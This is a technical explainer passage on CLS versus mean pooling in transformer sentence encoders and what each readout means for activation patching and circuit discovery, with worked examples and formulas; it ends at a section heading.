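# Classification-token and mean pooling in sentence-embedding transformers: where sentence information converges and what that means for finding circuits

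## How an encoder turns a sentence into one vector

A sentence embedding is a fixed-length vector that represents a whole text. Search engines, clustering tools and classifiers compare these vectors instead of the texts, assuming that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. Most current embedding models are transformers, which keep a separate vector for every token (a word or a piece of a word) through every layer. A six-token text therefore produces six vectors, and a rule called the readout turns them into one. The two common readouts are CLS pooling, which takes the vector of one special token at the front of the text, and mean pooling, which averages the vectors of all the tokens.

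The readout also matters for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by identifying the parts that produce it. Researchers usually work backwards from the output, so it matters whether the output is read from one token or from all of them.

The reason for embedding each text on its own is cost. A cross-encoder takes both texts as one input and outputs a score for the pair. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, calculated that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences in this way takes 49,995,000 runs of the network, about 65 hours on the hardware they used. A bi-encoder embeds each sentence once, which took them about 5 seconds, and then only has to compare vectors. (Late interaction, a scoring rule that keeps all the token vectors and matches them against each other, sits between the two.)

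### From words to token positions

The example here is BERT, an encoder introduced by Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018). BERT splits text into WordPieces, which are words and word fragments from a vocabulary of about 30,000, so a rare word can take up several tokens. It adds a CLS ("classification") token at the start and a SEP ("separator") token at the end. In the sentence "The river froze overnight", CLS is at position 0, the four words are at positions 1 to 4, and SEP is at position 5.

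Each position starts as the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token, one for its place in the sequence and one for the segment, which marks whether the token belongs to the first or second text of a pair. In BERT-base, the smaller of the two original models, these vectors have 768 components. Position 0 always has the same token (CLS), place and segment, so its starting vector is the same for "The river froze overnight" as for every other sentence. The model's layers must therefore have added anything the final CLS vector contains about rivers or ice.

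### One encoder layer

BERT-base has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small feed-forward network. The design comes almost unchanged from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. Write $x_i$ for the vector at position $i$ as it enters a layer. Leaving out bias terms, a head computes a query, a key and a value at every position:

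$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

It compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at all positions $j$, turns the results into positive weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to mix the values:

$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad o_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of a query vector, 64 in BERT-base. Suppose that in some head the CLS position puts a weight of 0.6 on "froze", 0.2 on "river" and 0.05 on each of the other four positions, including its own. The head then sums the six value vectors using those weights, multiplies the result by $W_O$, and adds it to the CLS vector.

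Attention in BERT is bidirectional. The index $j$ runs over the whole sequence, so the vector for "river" can include information from "froze", and vice versa. Models that generate text instead use a causal mask, which sets the weight to zero wherever $j$ comes after $i$.

In textbook descriptions, an attention layer stacks the results of all its heads and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that this equals a sum of separate head outputs, which allows a researcher to study or replace one head at a time. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running vector at each position, which the paper calls the residual stream.

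BERT applies layer normalisation after each addition. Position by position, in the form that *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) also uses, the layer is

$$c_i = \mathrm{LN}\Big(x_i + \sum_h o_i^{h}\Big), \qquad x_i' = \mathrm{LN}\big(c_i + \mathrm{MLP}(c_i)\big)$$

where $h$ runs over the heads and $x_i'$ goes on to the next layer. LN subtracts from a vector the mean of its components, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. The MLP multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by another. In BERT-base its inner layer has 3,072 units.

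Of these operations, only attention moves information between positions. The formulas for layer normalisation and the MLP contain a single index $i$, so each position's output depends only on that position's input. Vaswani and colleagues describe the MLP as acting on each position "separately and identically". The MLPs can heavily transform the information that attention has brought to a position, but without its attention heads, BERT would produce the same CLS vector for every text.

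BERT's normalisation acts on the stream itself, so the stream is not a simple running sum. Elhage and colleagues treat decoder-only models that normalise at the start of each layer, which affects only the copy that the layer reads, and they leave normalisation out for simplicity. In BERT, the output of a head in layer 2 (layers and heads count from zero here) passes through twenty normalisations before the final vector, even if no later head or MLP uses it. Each normalisation divides by a number that depends on the whole vector at that point. Contributions from different heads therefore add up exactly only if one freezes those divisors at their values from a particular run.

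### Reading out one vector

After the last layer the six positions of "The river froze overnight" hold six final vectors $h_0, \dots, h_5$. CLS pooling keeps the one at position 0:

$$e_{\text{CLS}} = h_0$$

Mean pooling takes the average. *KurdSTS* (2025), a paper on sentence similarity in Kurdish, gives the usual formula, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_i h_i$ for a text of $T$ tokens. In practice software runs many texts at once and fills the shorter ones up with padding tokens. If the river sentence shares a batch with one of nine tokens, it gets three padding positions, and these must not count. A mask $m_i$, equal to 1 at real tokens and 0 at padding, takes care of this:

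$$e_{\text{mean}} = \frac{\sum_i m_i h_i}{\sum_i m_i}$$

The same mask stops the real tokens from attending to the padding. CLS and SEP count as real tokens, so each of the six vectors in the example has a weight of one sixth.

BERT also comes with a component that its software calls the pooler, and it is easy to confuse with CLS pooling. The pooler takes the CLS vector and puts it through one more dense layer and a tanh function, which squeezes every component into the range from −1 to 1:

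$$p = \tanh(W_p h_0 + b_p)$$

PaddleNLP, a port of BERT to another software library, implements the pooler in three lines, with a square matrix $W_p$. According to Hugging Face's *BERT* documentation page, the pooler's weights are learned through next-sentence prediction, a pre-training task in which the model guesses whether the second of two texts followed the first in the corpus. Someone who uses Hugging Face's "pooler output" as the CLS embedding is working with a different vector, produced by applying one more nonlinear step to that embedding.

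Neither readout gives good embeddings after pre-training alone. Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that the CLS vector is "not a meaningful sentence representation without fine-tuning". Reimers and Gurevych compared vector similarity with human similarity ratings on seven datasets. The rank correlation (times 100) averaged 54.81 for the mean of BERT's outputs and 29.19 for the CLS vector. The average of GloVe vectors, an older kind of word vector that ignores context, scored higher, at 61.32.

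### Similarity and contrastive training

Embedding models usually compare two vectors by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, and the vectors' lengths don't affect it.

Contrastive training adjusts the whole encoder so that this number becomes useful. Each training example pairs a query $q$ with a matching text $p^+$, and the loss is low when their similarity is high relative to that between $q$ and a set of non-matching texts $p^-$:

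$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(q,\,p^+)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(q,\,p^+)/\tau} + \sum_{p^-} e^{\cos(q,\,p^-)/\tau}}$$

Most of the non-matching texts are paired with other queries in the same batch. The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes non-matching texts that are close to the query from those that are clearly different. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) follows a typical recipe, training on a million triplets of a query, a matching passage and a "hard negative" (a non-matching passage that resembles a match) in batches of 1,024. It uses mean pooling and multiplies cosines by 20, which is a temperature of 0.05.

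Both readouts are in current use. IBM's retrieval models, described in *Granite Embedding Multilingual R2 Models* (2026), use CLS pooling, and their loss uses the cosine between CLS vectors. The larger of the two models has 22 layers, and unlike in BERT, only every third layer has attention over the full text. In the other layers, a token can attend only to its neighbourhood, which affects how information reaches the CLS position. Google's model in *EmbeddingGemma* (2025) uses mean pooling over a 24-layer bidirectional encoder, then linear layers expand the average from 768 dimensions to 3,072 and reduce it back to 768. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) starts from models built to generate text, removes the causal mask so that every token can attend in both directions, and uses mean pooling.

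It is hard to say whether mean pooling or CLS pooling is the norm. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (2026) calls mean pooling a widely used paradigm, and *LMK > CLS* (2026) describes CLS pooling in much the same way. Another option, last-token pooling, suits models that keep the causal mask, because only the last position can draw on the entire text. IBM used it for the larger "teacher" models whose similarity scores its own encoders learned to imitate. Teacher and student did not need the same pooling method, because the student imitated scores rather than vectors.

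### Circuits and patching

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that reproduces a given behaviour. Researchers look for circuits by intervening on the network, either by hand or with search algorithms, and the basic intervention is activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain it with a model that predicts the next word. In their example, a researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores its internal activations. The researcher then runs it twice on "The Colosseum is in", the second time replacing one activation with its stored value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the replacement shifts the answer from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries some information about which landmark the prompt named.

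The same procedure works on the river sentence once there is something to measure. Let the clean text be "The river froze overnight" and the corrupted text "The river flooded overnight", and let the output be the cosine similarity to the query "ice on the water". Suppose the clean text scores 0.70 and the corrupted one 0.30 (the numbers are invented). Now run the corrupted text with the output of head 2.3, which is head 3 in layer 2, replaced at all positions by its value from the clean run, and suppose the score rises to 0.40. Recovery is the share of the difference that the patch restores:

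$$\text{recovery} = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{corrupted}}}{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{0.40 - 0.30}{0.70 - 0.30} = 0.25$$

A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a recovery of 1 means it fully restored the clean score. Values can fall outside this range, for example when a patch moves the score in the wrong direction.

The recovery of 0.25 does not show how head 2.3 affects the final vector. Its output may reach that vector directly through the residual stream, without passing through any later head or MLP, or it may matter only because a later component uses it. Path patching separates these cases by patching only chosen connections. To test the connection from head 2.3 to head 4.1, one first computes what head 4.1 would output if head 2.3 had its clean value and every other head and MLP before head 4.1 kept its corrupted value. One then runs the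 corrupted text, replacing only head 4.1's output with the computed one. If the score reaches 0.38, a recovery of 0.20, most of head 2.3's effect can travel through head 4.1. To test the direct path, one gives head 2.3 its clean value and holds all later heads and MLPs at their corrupted values, so that the change reaches the final vector only through the residual stream.

Patching one head at a time can miss important parts of a circuit. GPT-2 small, an early text-generating model, has a well-studied circuit for completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with the right name. Zhang and Nanda tried to recover that circuit by patching single heads. They detected only one of the three main heads that copy the name to the output when they used the difference between the two names' scores as the measure. They concluded that a full account needs path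 patching and manual inspection as well.

In all these language-model examples, the place to measure is obvious. A next-token model makes its prediction at the last position of the prompt, the only position that can draw on the whole prompt. The prediction is one score for each word in the vocabulary, so the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome" is a natural quantity to track. An embedding's components have no such labels, and none of its 768 numbers means "ice". In *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*, Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff (2024) applied activation patching to a search model with CLS pooling. They had to add a second text, the query, and track the ranking score between the two. The attention pattern doesn't single out a position either, because bidirectional attention lets all six positions of the river sentence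 draw on all the others from the first layer on. Only the readout can single one out, as CLS pooling does, whereas mean pooling averages all six.

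## Which computations can reach the output under each pooling rule

### Three meanings of "bottleneck"

Papers on pooling often describe a readout as a bottleneck, which can mean three things. It can refer to wiring, where all information must pass through one place to reach the output. It can refer to capacity, the limit on how much one vector with $d$ components can hold. Or it can refer to a training pressure, where the loss pushes a model to gather information at a particular depth or position. The wiring follows from the architecture and is the same for random and trained weights. Finding a training pressure requires a trained model and an experiment.

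CLS pooling and mean pooling produce vectors with the same capacity. In BERT-base, each has 768 components. *Scalable Vision Transformers with Hierarchical Pooling* (2021), a paper on image models, objects to relying on a "single class token with limited capacity" (the class token is the image model's CLS) and averages the final token vectors instead. That average is as wide as the class token it replaces, so the change gives the classifier access to more positions but not a larger vector.

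A separate body of theory covers what vectors of a given width can do. It applies equally to CLS pooling and mean pooling because it doesn't depend on how a model computes its vectors. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) starts from a table with a row for each query, a column for each document and a 1 wherever the document is relevant. It studies how many dimensions the vectors need for every query to score its relevant documents above the rest, which depends heavily on the table. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) cites an old theorem that $2k+1$ dimensions are enough if no query has more than $k$ relevant documents, however many documents there are. Five dimensions are therefore enough for two relevant documents per query, although the gap between relevant and irrelevant scores may be tiny. At the other extreme, *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*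 (2026) constructs tables for which the dimension has to grow exponentially with a size parameter. By the old theorem, some queries in those tables must have enormous numbers of relevant documents.

*Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues, 2026) compares encoders trained to recognise authors using the same data and loss but different ways of scoring two passages. Recall among the top 20 results was 0.121 with mean pooling and 0.485 with late interaction. Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues argue that mean pooling scales the training signal to each of the $m$ tokens by the same factor, $1/m$, so the encoder has to coordinate the whole sequence until the average points in a direction that identifies the author. They call this a "consolidation bottleneck".

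They also argue that an average can't hold more information about the author than the full set of token vectors it comes from. That is true, but it is equally true of the CLS vector, which is also computed from the full set. Their example, that mean pooling can't distinguish two passages with the same function words in a different order, is less convincing. It would hold if each word had one fixed vector, but a transformer's final vectors depend on word order through position information and attention, so the two averages will normally differ.

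The two pooling rules differ in where and how information from different positions is last combined. Under CLS pooling, this happens in the last layer's attention, with weights that depend on the text, and that layer's MLP then processes the result. Under mean pooling, it happens after the last layer, with equal weights, and no nonlinear step follows unless the designers add one.

### Working backwards from the output

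*Information Flow Routes* (2024) treats a language model as a graph. Each node is a token's vector at one layer, and the edges are the attention, feed-forward and residual steps that connect the nodes. The method starts at the node that makes the prediction and traces back through the layers, keeping the edges that matter most. Starting from a sentence embedding and keeping every edge shows which nodes can affect that embedding.

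Take a model with 6 layers and 12 heads per layer. This is the shape of TAS-B, the search model with CLS pooling that Chen and colleagues studied. Let the text be "The river froze overnight and thawed by noon", which comes to ten tokens with CLS and SEP if each word is one token. The layers are 0 to 5. Writing $x_j$ for the vectors that enter layer 5, the embedding under CLS pooling is

$$h_0 = \mathrm{LN}\big(c_0 + \mathrm{MLP}(c_0)\big), \qquad c_0 = \mathrm{LN}\Big(x_0 + \sum_h W_O^h \sum_j A^h_{0j}\, W_V^h x_j\Big)$$

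The formula includes the MLP only at position 0, and the only attention weights in it are $A_{0j}$, which depend on the CLS query and the keys at all ten positions. So the layer-5 queries, head outputs and MLP outputs at the other nine positions can't affect the embedding. Those positions affect it in layer 5 only through their keys and values.

This restriction applies only to the final layer. Layer 4 produces all ten vectors $x_j$ in the formula, so anything that a head or MLP adds at any position in that layer can affect the output. The same is true of layers 0 to 3.

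Under mean pooling, the embedding is the average of the final vectors $h_0$ to $h_9$, so the output of every head and MLP, including those in the last layer, can affect it at every position.

Engineers use the same fact to save computation. A text-generating model predicts the next word from the last position only, and *InAttention* (2024) points out that its final attention layer therefore needs $T$ query-key pairs for a text of $T$ tokens instead of $(T^2+T)/2$. For ten tokens, that is 10 pairs instead of 55. An encoder with CLS pooling saves more, needing 10 pairs instead of 100, because without a causal mask every token attends to all ten. In *Learning to Skip for Language Modeling* (2023), tokens can skip a layer. The layer still computes their keys and values, because other tokens may attend to them, but it can omit their queries. With CLS pooling, the last layer can do the same for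 every position except CLS.

With CLS pooling in the example, layers 0 to 4 contribute $5 \times 12 \times 10 = 600$ head outputs and layer 5 adds the 12 at position 0, for a total of 612. The MLPs contribute $5 \times 10 + 1 = 51$ outputs.

| Position-specific outputs (6 layers, 12 heads, 10 tokens) | CLS pooling | Mean pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Head outputs that can affect the embedding | 612 | 720 |
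| MLP outputs that can affect the embedding | 51 | 60 |
| Head outputs with a direct path to the embedding | 72 | 720 |

The first two rows differ by only 15 per cent. With $L$ layers and $n$ tokens, the share of outputs that have no influence is $(n-1)/(nL)$. This share never exceeds $1/L$, so it shrinks as models get deeper. For a 12-layer model with the same ten tokens, it is 7.5 per cent.

The readouts differ in the last row. A direct path stays within the residual stream of a single position, so under CLS pooling only the outputs at position 0 have one. Those are one in ten of the outputs here and would be one in a hundred for a text of 100 tokens. Suppose that head 2.3 writes something useful at "froze". Under CLS pooling, that information can reach the embedding only if a head in layer 3, 4 or 5 moves it to position 0, perhaps by way of another word. Under mean pooling, it can also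 stay at "froze" and enter the average with a weight of one tenth.

If a researcher uses path patching to test the direct path from head 2.3 at the position of "froze" to the output of a CLS-pooled model, the recovery will be exactly 0 whatever the head does, because the pooling uses only the CLS position. This result is therefore not evidence about whether the head is important.

The 72 head outputs at the CLS position are also a bottleneck, because information about the text can reach the CLS embedding only through them. The CLS vector starts out the same for every text, so if these outputs were frozen at fixed values, the model would always produce the same embedding. Under mean pooling, even if all 720 head outputs were frozen, each token's starting vector would still go through the MLPs at its position and into the average, so the embedding would still depend on which words the text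 contains.

A method that ignores token positions can't detect any of this. Under either readout, all 72 of the model's heads can affect the embedding, because even those in the last layer do so at position 0. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) criticise existing search methods for treating a component as equally relevant at all positions. They extend edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, so that it scores token positions separately. For texts of different lengths, they match spans with similar meanings. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) made one decision per connection across all positions, and acknowledges that such a search can't detect whether two circuits use the same connection at different positions. A position-aware search of the example model under CLS pooling could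 drop 108 head outputs and 9 MLP outputs before it starts, or keep them to test the software, since any nonzero effect would be a bug.

Which computations can reach the output depends on the last step in the whole model that mixes positions, and that step may come after the encoder. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) studies Laya, a model that chooses between answer options by reading one score at a marker token in front of each option. Laya has a 28-layer encoder, but two more transformer layers mix all the token vectors before the model reads the scores. Everything the encoder's last layer writes, at every position, can therefore still affect the scores, and the outputs that cannot are in the second added layer. A dense layer on top of a pooled vector, such as BERT's pooler, does not mix positions, so it leaves the counts unchanged.

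### How direct a direct path is

In a model built like BERT, even a direct path passes through the later normalisations. Suppose a patch changes a head's output and raises the standard deviation of the CLS vector by 5 per cent. The next normalisation divides by the larger number, so everything else in the vector shrinks by nearly 5 per cent, and the measured effect of the patch includes that shrinkage. A direct path is therefore only approximately linear, so doubling a head's output doesn't exactly double its effect.

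ModernBERT, a more recent encoder introduced in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024), normalises at the start of each block, so the stream itself remains a plain sum. If a final normalisation follows, CLS pooling has a small advantage. That normalisation divides the whole CLS vector by one number. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on a vector's length, so this number has no effect on it as long as the normalisation adds no learned shift (ModernBERT's normalisations have none). Under mean pooling, each position has its own divisor, and these divisors do affect the similarity because they set how much each position counts in the average.

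### One attention layer can imitate averaging

Despite the different wiring, a CLS-pooled model with one extra layer can compute everything a mean-pooled model can, with at most a negligible difference. The argument relies on weights constructed by hand, which training might never find.

Add a layer on top of a mean-pooled model, and let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ here stand for all the vectors that enter it, with $x_{\text{CLS}}$ among them. Set the query matrices of the new layer to zero. All attention scores are then zero, and the softmax gives every position a weight of $1/n$. A head in BERT-base can carry only 64 components, so let the first head copy components 1 to 64, the second 65 to 128, and so on, until the twelve heads together have copied all 768. Let each $W_O$ also multiply the result by a factor $\alpha$. The heads then add $\alpha \bar{x}$ to the CLS position, where $\bar{x}$ is the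 average of all $n$ vectors, and the layer produces

$$c_{\text{CLS}} = \mathrm{LN}\big(x_{\text{CLS}} + \alpha \bar{x}\big) = \mathrm{LN}\Big(\bar{x} + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, x_{\text{CLS}}\Big)$$

The second form holds because layer normalisation removes any overall scale. The unwanted term is the CLS token's own vector, which the residual stream carries forward regardless of what the heads do. With $\alpha = 1$ and ten tokens, the result is a poor approximation of mean pooling because CLS has a weight of 1.1 and every other token 0.1. With $\alpha = 100$ the weights are 0.11 and 0.10, and increasing $\alpha$ further brings them arbitrarily close.

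With the MLP set to zero, only the normalisation remains, which subtracts the mean of the vector's components from each component and rescales the vector. The rescaling doesn't affect cosine similarity. The subtraction can change the vector's direction slightly, but it does nothing if the incoming vector's components already average to zero, as they do straight after a layer normalisation with no learned scale or shift.

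Mean pooling can likewise approximate the output of a CLS-pooled model if one more layer is added. In that layer, every position puts nearly all its attention on CLS and copies that vector with a large $\alpha$, so the final vectors and their average are all close to the normalised CLS vector. This needs queries and keys that can reliably pick out CLS, for instance through a component that is large only at position 0.

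Uniform attention is a standard device in theoretical work on transformers. In a proof in *Do Efficient Transformers Really Save Computation?* (2024), a head averages the vectors of the previous $B$ tokens by attending to them equally, and an MLP then multiplies by $B$ to recover the sum. Trained models may work differently. For image transformers, *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) recomputes the final CLS output from either the image patches alone or the CLS vector that the skip connection carries over from the previous layer. In the smaller models the final output depends on integrating the patches, but in the larger ones the CLS vector is nearly finished before the last layer, which attends only weakly to the patches and makes small corrections. That amounts to a small $\alpha$, the opposite of the construction. Text encoders may behave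 differently, but this result is a reason not to assume that the last layer does the pooling just because it could.

### When attention has a window

Unlike the models discussed so far, ModernBERT lets CLS attend to the whole text in only a minority of its layers. Warner and colleagues gave every third layer global attention and restricted the rest to a sliding window of 128 tokens, 64 on each side. According to Khan and colleagues, the global layers of the 28-layer large model are 0, 3, 6 and so on up to 27. In the 22-layer base model, the same pattern makes layer 21 global, so the final layer has global attention in both models.

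CLS is the first token, so in a local layer it can attend only to positions 0 to 64. Suppose "froze" is at position 500 in a 1,000-token document. In a 22-layer model with full attention, CLS could attend to that position directly in any layer, with any of 264 heads. In ModernBERT-base it can do so only in the eight global layers, with 96 heads. The 14 local layers can still relay information, each moving it up to 64 positions. The two local layers between one global layer and the next can therefore bring information to CLS from as far as position 128, but not from position 500.

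The windows make the routes longer, but they don't reduce the number of outputs that can affect the embedding, because the final layer is global. CLS can read all positions there, so everything written below that layer can still matter, as with full attention. If ModernBERT-base instead stopped after layer 20, its last two layers would be local. CLS would read only positions 0 to 64 in layer 20, so anything layer 19 writes beyond position 64 would be lost, as would anything layer 18 writes beyond position 128. In a document of 1,000 tokens, most of what layers 18 to 20 write would have no influence on a CLS embedding, whereas all of it would contribute to a mean-pooled one.

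ModernBERT's developers considered its attention windows when they offered a choice of pooling. In *Add ModernBERT to Transformers*, the discussion about adding the model to Hugging Face's library, warner-benjamin (2024) asked for mean pooling as an option for classifiers because CLS doesn't see everything in all the layers. He thought that mean pooling "could outperform CLS on greater than 128 token sequences". Hugging Face's *ModernBERT* documentation page includes a similar note about long sequences, although the default is still CLS pooling. Both arguments are based on the model's architecture, without measurements. By the same reasoning, the restriction on CLS begins earlier, at 66 tokens, because CLS is the first token and can use only the right half of its window.

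The window hardly matters for short texts. Khan and colleagues note that the local layers already cover most of the sequence in their experiments, where inputs averaged 101 tokens. The information they traced also moved only a short distance, from the name of an answer option to the marker just before it.

### Why replacing every position locates nothing

The wiring also limits what patching experiments can show. In a model that is a plain sequence of layers, copying the complete state after some layer, at all positions, from one run into another can't show at which depth the model computes something.

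Write $X^{(\ell)}$ for the vectors at all positions as they enter layer $\ell$. In a strictly sequential stack each layer computes its output from these vectors alone, and the readout $g$ uses only the final ones:

$$X^{(\ell+1)} = F_\ell\big(X^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad e = g\big(X^{(L)}\big)$$

If we run the model on a target text but replace $X^{(\ell)}$ with the vectors $X_s^{(\ell)}$ from a source text of the same length, the next layer computes $F_\ell(X_s^{(\ell)}) = X_s^{(\ell+1)}$, as it did in the source run. Every later layer then also receives the same input as in the source run, so the model outputs exactly the source text's embedding.

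This holds for every layer $\ell$ and for both readouts. In the earlier example, the text with "froze" scored 0.70 against the query and the text with "flooded" scored 0.30. Moving the complete state from the first run to the second at layer 0 is equivalent to replacing the input text with the other sentence, so the score becomes 0.70. Moving it at layer 5 also gives 0.70, and recovery is 1 at every layer.

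*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) studies a text-generating model and patches the residual stream only at the last token before the model's choice, because "residual propagation makes all-position patching uninformative".

This argument can also be used to check published results. Kulumba and colleagues describe their patch as replacing the hidden states of a passage by a different author with those of a passage by the right author, at one layer, then running the rest of the encoder. For the mean-pooled model, the resulting curve crosses chance at about layer 9 and is nearly perfect by layer 13. A complete replacement in a sequential stack would instead give the same patched score at every layer. The two passages in a pair differ by up to five tokens out of about 130, so a few positions may have kept their old values, but this seems far too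 little to explain results near chance. Their mean-pooled model also isn't strictly sequential, since its readout combines vectors from all the layers. A patch at layer 3 would replace nearly everything such a readout uses, and a patch at layer 20 only a small part, so recovery should tend to fall with depth, but it rises. Most likely, the patch covered less than the description suggests, and how to interpret the curves depends on which part it covered.

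A patch can locate something only if it leaves part of the target run in place, so that the patched and unpatched parts compete. One way to do this is to patch only some positions. Khan and colleagues gave Laya questions in which they had moved each option's name onto another option's description, which often misled their fine-tuned version of the model. They then restored the vectors from the original question for one kind of token at a time. Restoring the markers undid the damage from layer 16 of 28 onwards, while restoring the tokens of the descriptions, the question or the text had no effect. The architecture would have allowed the markers to collect the names at almost any depth, and the researchers had predicted that this would happen in the first third of the network. That was one of nine predictions that failed, out of twelve that could be scored.

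The other way is to intervene on one type of component, even at every position, and leave the rest of the stream alone. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) set the attention outputs to zero at every position from a chosen layer through the last while the model added three-digit numbers. Starting at layer 16 or earlier ruined the model's accuracy, but starting at layer 17 or later made almost no difference. The last position evidently needed no more information from the other positions from layer 17 on.

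Even a patch at a single position can be trivial if it covers everything the readout uses. In Mamba-130M, a text model that doesn't use attention, patching the readout position after the final block gave a recovery of exactly 1.000. *Refit the Probe* (2026) treats this result as a check on the software. Patching one block earlier gave a recovery of about 0.98 on two test tasks, which is informative because the last block could still draw on the corrupted text at all other positions. In an encoder with CLS pooling, the trivial patch is at position 0 after the last layer. Chen and colleagues' finding that the signal in TAS-B moves to the CLS position in layers 4 and 5 is informative because they patched at the start of each layer, with at least one attention layer still to come. Under mean pooling, no single-position patch is trivial at any depth. After the last layer of the ten-token example,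 a patch at "froze" replaces only one of the ten vectors in the average, and the other nine still come from the corrupted run.

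## What averaging keeps, dilutes and cancels

### The embedding as a sum over positions

The average in mean pooling splits into one term per position. For a text of $n$ tokens, not counting padding,

$$e = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \frac{h_i}{n}$$

and $h_i/n$ is the contribution of position $i$. This sum is exact. Linear layers after the average, such as those in EmbeddingGemma, don't spoil it, because a linear layer can process the terms one at a time and add up the results.

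Let a second text have $m$ tokens, final vectors $g_j$ and embedding $f$. The dot product of the two embeddings is

$$e \cdot f = \frac{1}{nm} \sum_{i}\sum_{j} h_i \cdot g_j$$

which is the average over every pairing of a token from one text with a token from the other. Under CLS pooling the dot product has only one term, $h_0 \cdot g_0$. Late interaction starts from a similar table of token pairs but keeps only the best match for each token of one text. Mean pooling keeps the whole table, so a perfect match between two words is averaged with all the poor ones.

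As in the river example, the average normally includes CLS and SEP. *Contrastive Learning-based Sentence Encoders Implicitly Weight Informative Words* (Kurita, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2023) also includes the special tokens among the $n$ vectors in its description of the input and pooling step. Special tokens make up a large share of short texts. Two four-word sentences, each with CLS and SEP added, form 36 token pairs between them, and 20 of them include at least one special token.

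### A small example

If a text has four positions with final vectors $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$, their mean is $(1,1)$. Adding $(4,0)$ to the first vector moves the mean by a quarter of that change, $(1,0)$, to $(2,1)$. In a text of 100 positions, the same change would move the mean by only $(0.04, 0)$.

If we also subtract $(4,0)$ from the second vector, the mean returns to $(1,1)$. Two of the four final vectors have changed a lot, but the embedding is identical, so no score computed from the embedding can detect the change, which is a problem for circuit scores too.

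Mean pooling weights all positions equally, but longer vectors have more influence on the mean. If three positions hold $(1,0)$ and the fourth holds $(0,1)$, the mean points 18 degrees away from the majority. If the fourth holds $(0,9)$, the angle is 72 degrees. BERT's last layer normalisation limits this effect by giving every final vector the same length, $\sqrt{768}$ or about 27.7, before applying a learned scale and shift. Only the scale and shift can then make the lengths differ.

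What the average keeps in full is whatever all positions have in common. Write each final vector as a shared part $s$ plus an individual part $u_i$, so that

$$e = s + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i$$

If the individual parts have the same length and are at right angles to each other, their average is shorter than each part by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. With 100 positions, the average of the individual parts is a tenth as long as one part, and each part contributes only a hundredth of its length, while the shared part $s$ keeps its full length. A model can therefore keep information from being diluted by using attention to copy it to every position.

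### What cosine similarity adds

The lengths in the denominator of cosine similarity are themselves built from token pairs, this time within each text: $\lVert e \rVert^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i\sum_k h_i \cdot h_k$. Substituting this makes $n$ and $m$ drop out:

$$\cos(e,f) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} h_i \cdot g_j}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,k} h_i \cdot h_k}\;\sqrt{\sum_{j,l} g_j \cdot g_l}}$$

Averaging and summing therefore give the same cosine. Dilution remains with summing, because one position in a long text still supplies only a small part of the sum. In the four-position example, changing the first vector raises the cosine with a query at $(1,0)$ from 0.71 to 0.89. The same change in a 100-position text with the same starting mean raises it only to 0.72.

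The denominator also makes the effect of a change depend on the rest of the text. If a patch moves $e$ by a small amount $\delta$, the cosine changes by approximately

$$\frac{1}{\lVert e \rVert}\left(\frac{f}{\lVert f \rVert} - \cos(e,f)\,\frac{e}{\lVert e \rVert}\right)\cdot \delta$$

A change along $e$ has no effect on the cosine, since it alters only the length. Because of the factor $1/\lVert e \rVert$, the same change has a larger effect when the token vectors largely cancel and leave a short embedding. For one fixed run, a researcher can still divide every token-pair term by the two lengths and get shares that add up to the cosine. Those shares don't predict the effect of changing a position's vector, because the lengths would change as well.

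### A position is not a word

The contribution of the position where "froze" stands is easily mistaken for the contribution of the word "froze". Replacing "froze" with "flooded" changes one starting vector, but attention then carries the difference to the other positions, and all six final vectors may change:

$$e' - e = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=0}^{5}\left(h_i' - h_i\right)$$

Suppose the vector at the position of "froze" moves by 6 units in some direction and the other five vectors each move by 2 units in the same direction. The embedding then moves by $16/6$, or about 2.7 units. More than half of that movement comes from positions where the word hasn't changed. Averaging scales the change in each final vector by $1/n$, but it doesn't limit a word's total effect in the same way, because changing one word can move the vectors at every position.

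Subtracting $h_i/n$ from the embedding does not fully remove the word at position $i$, because traces of the word remain at the other positions.

### Breaking the average into features

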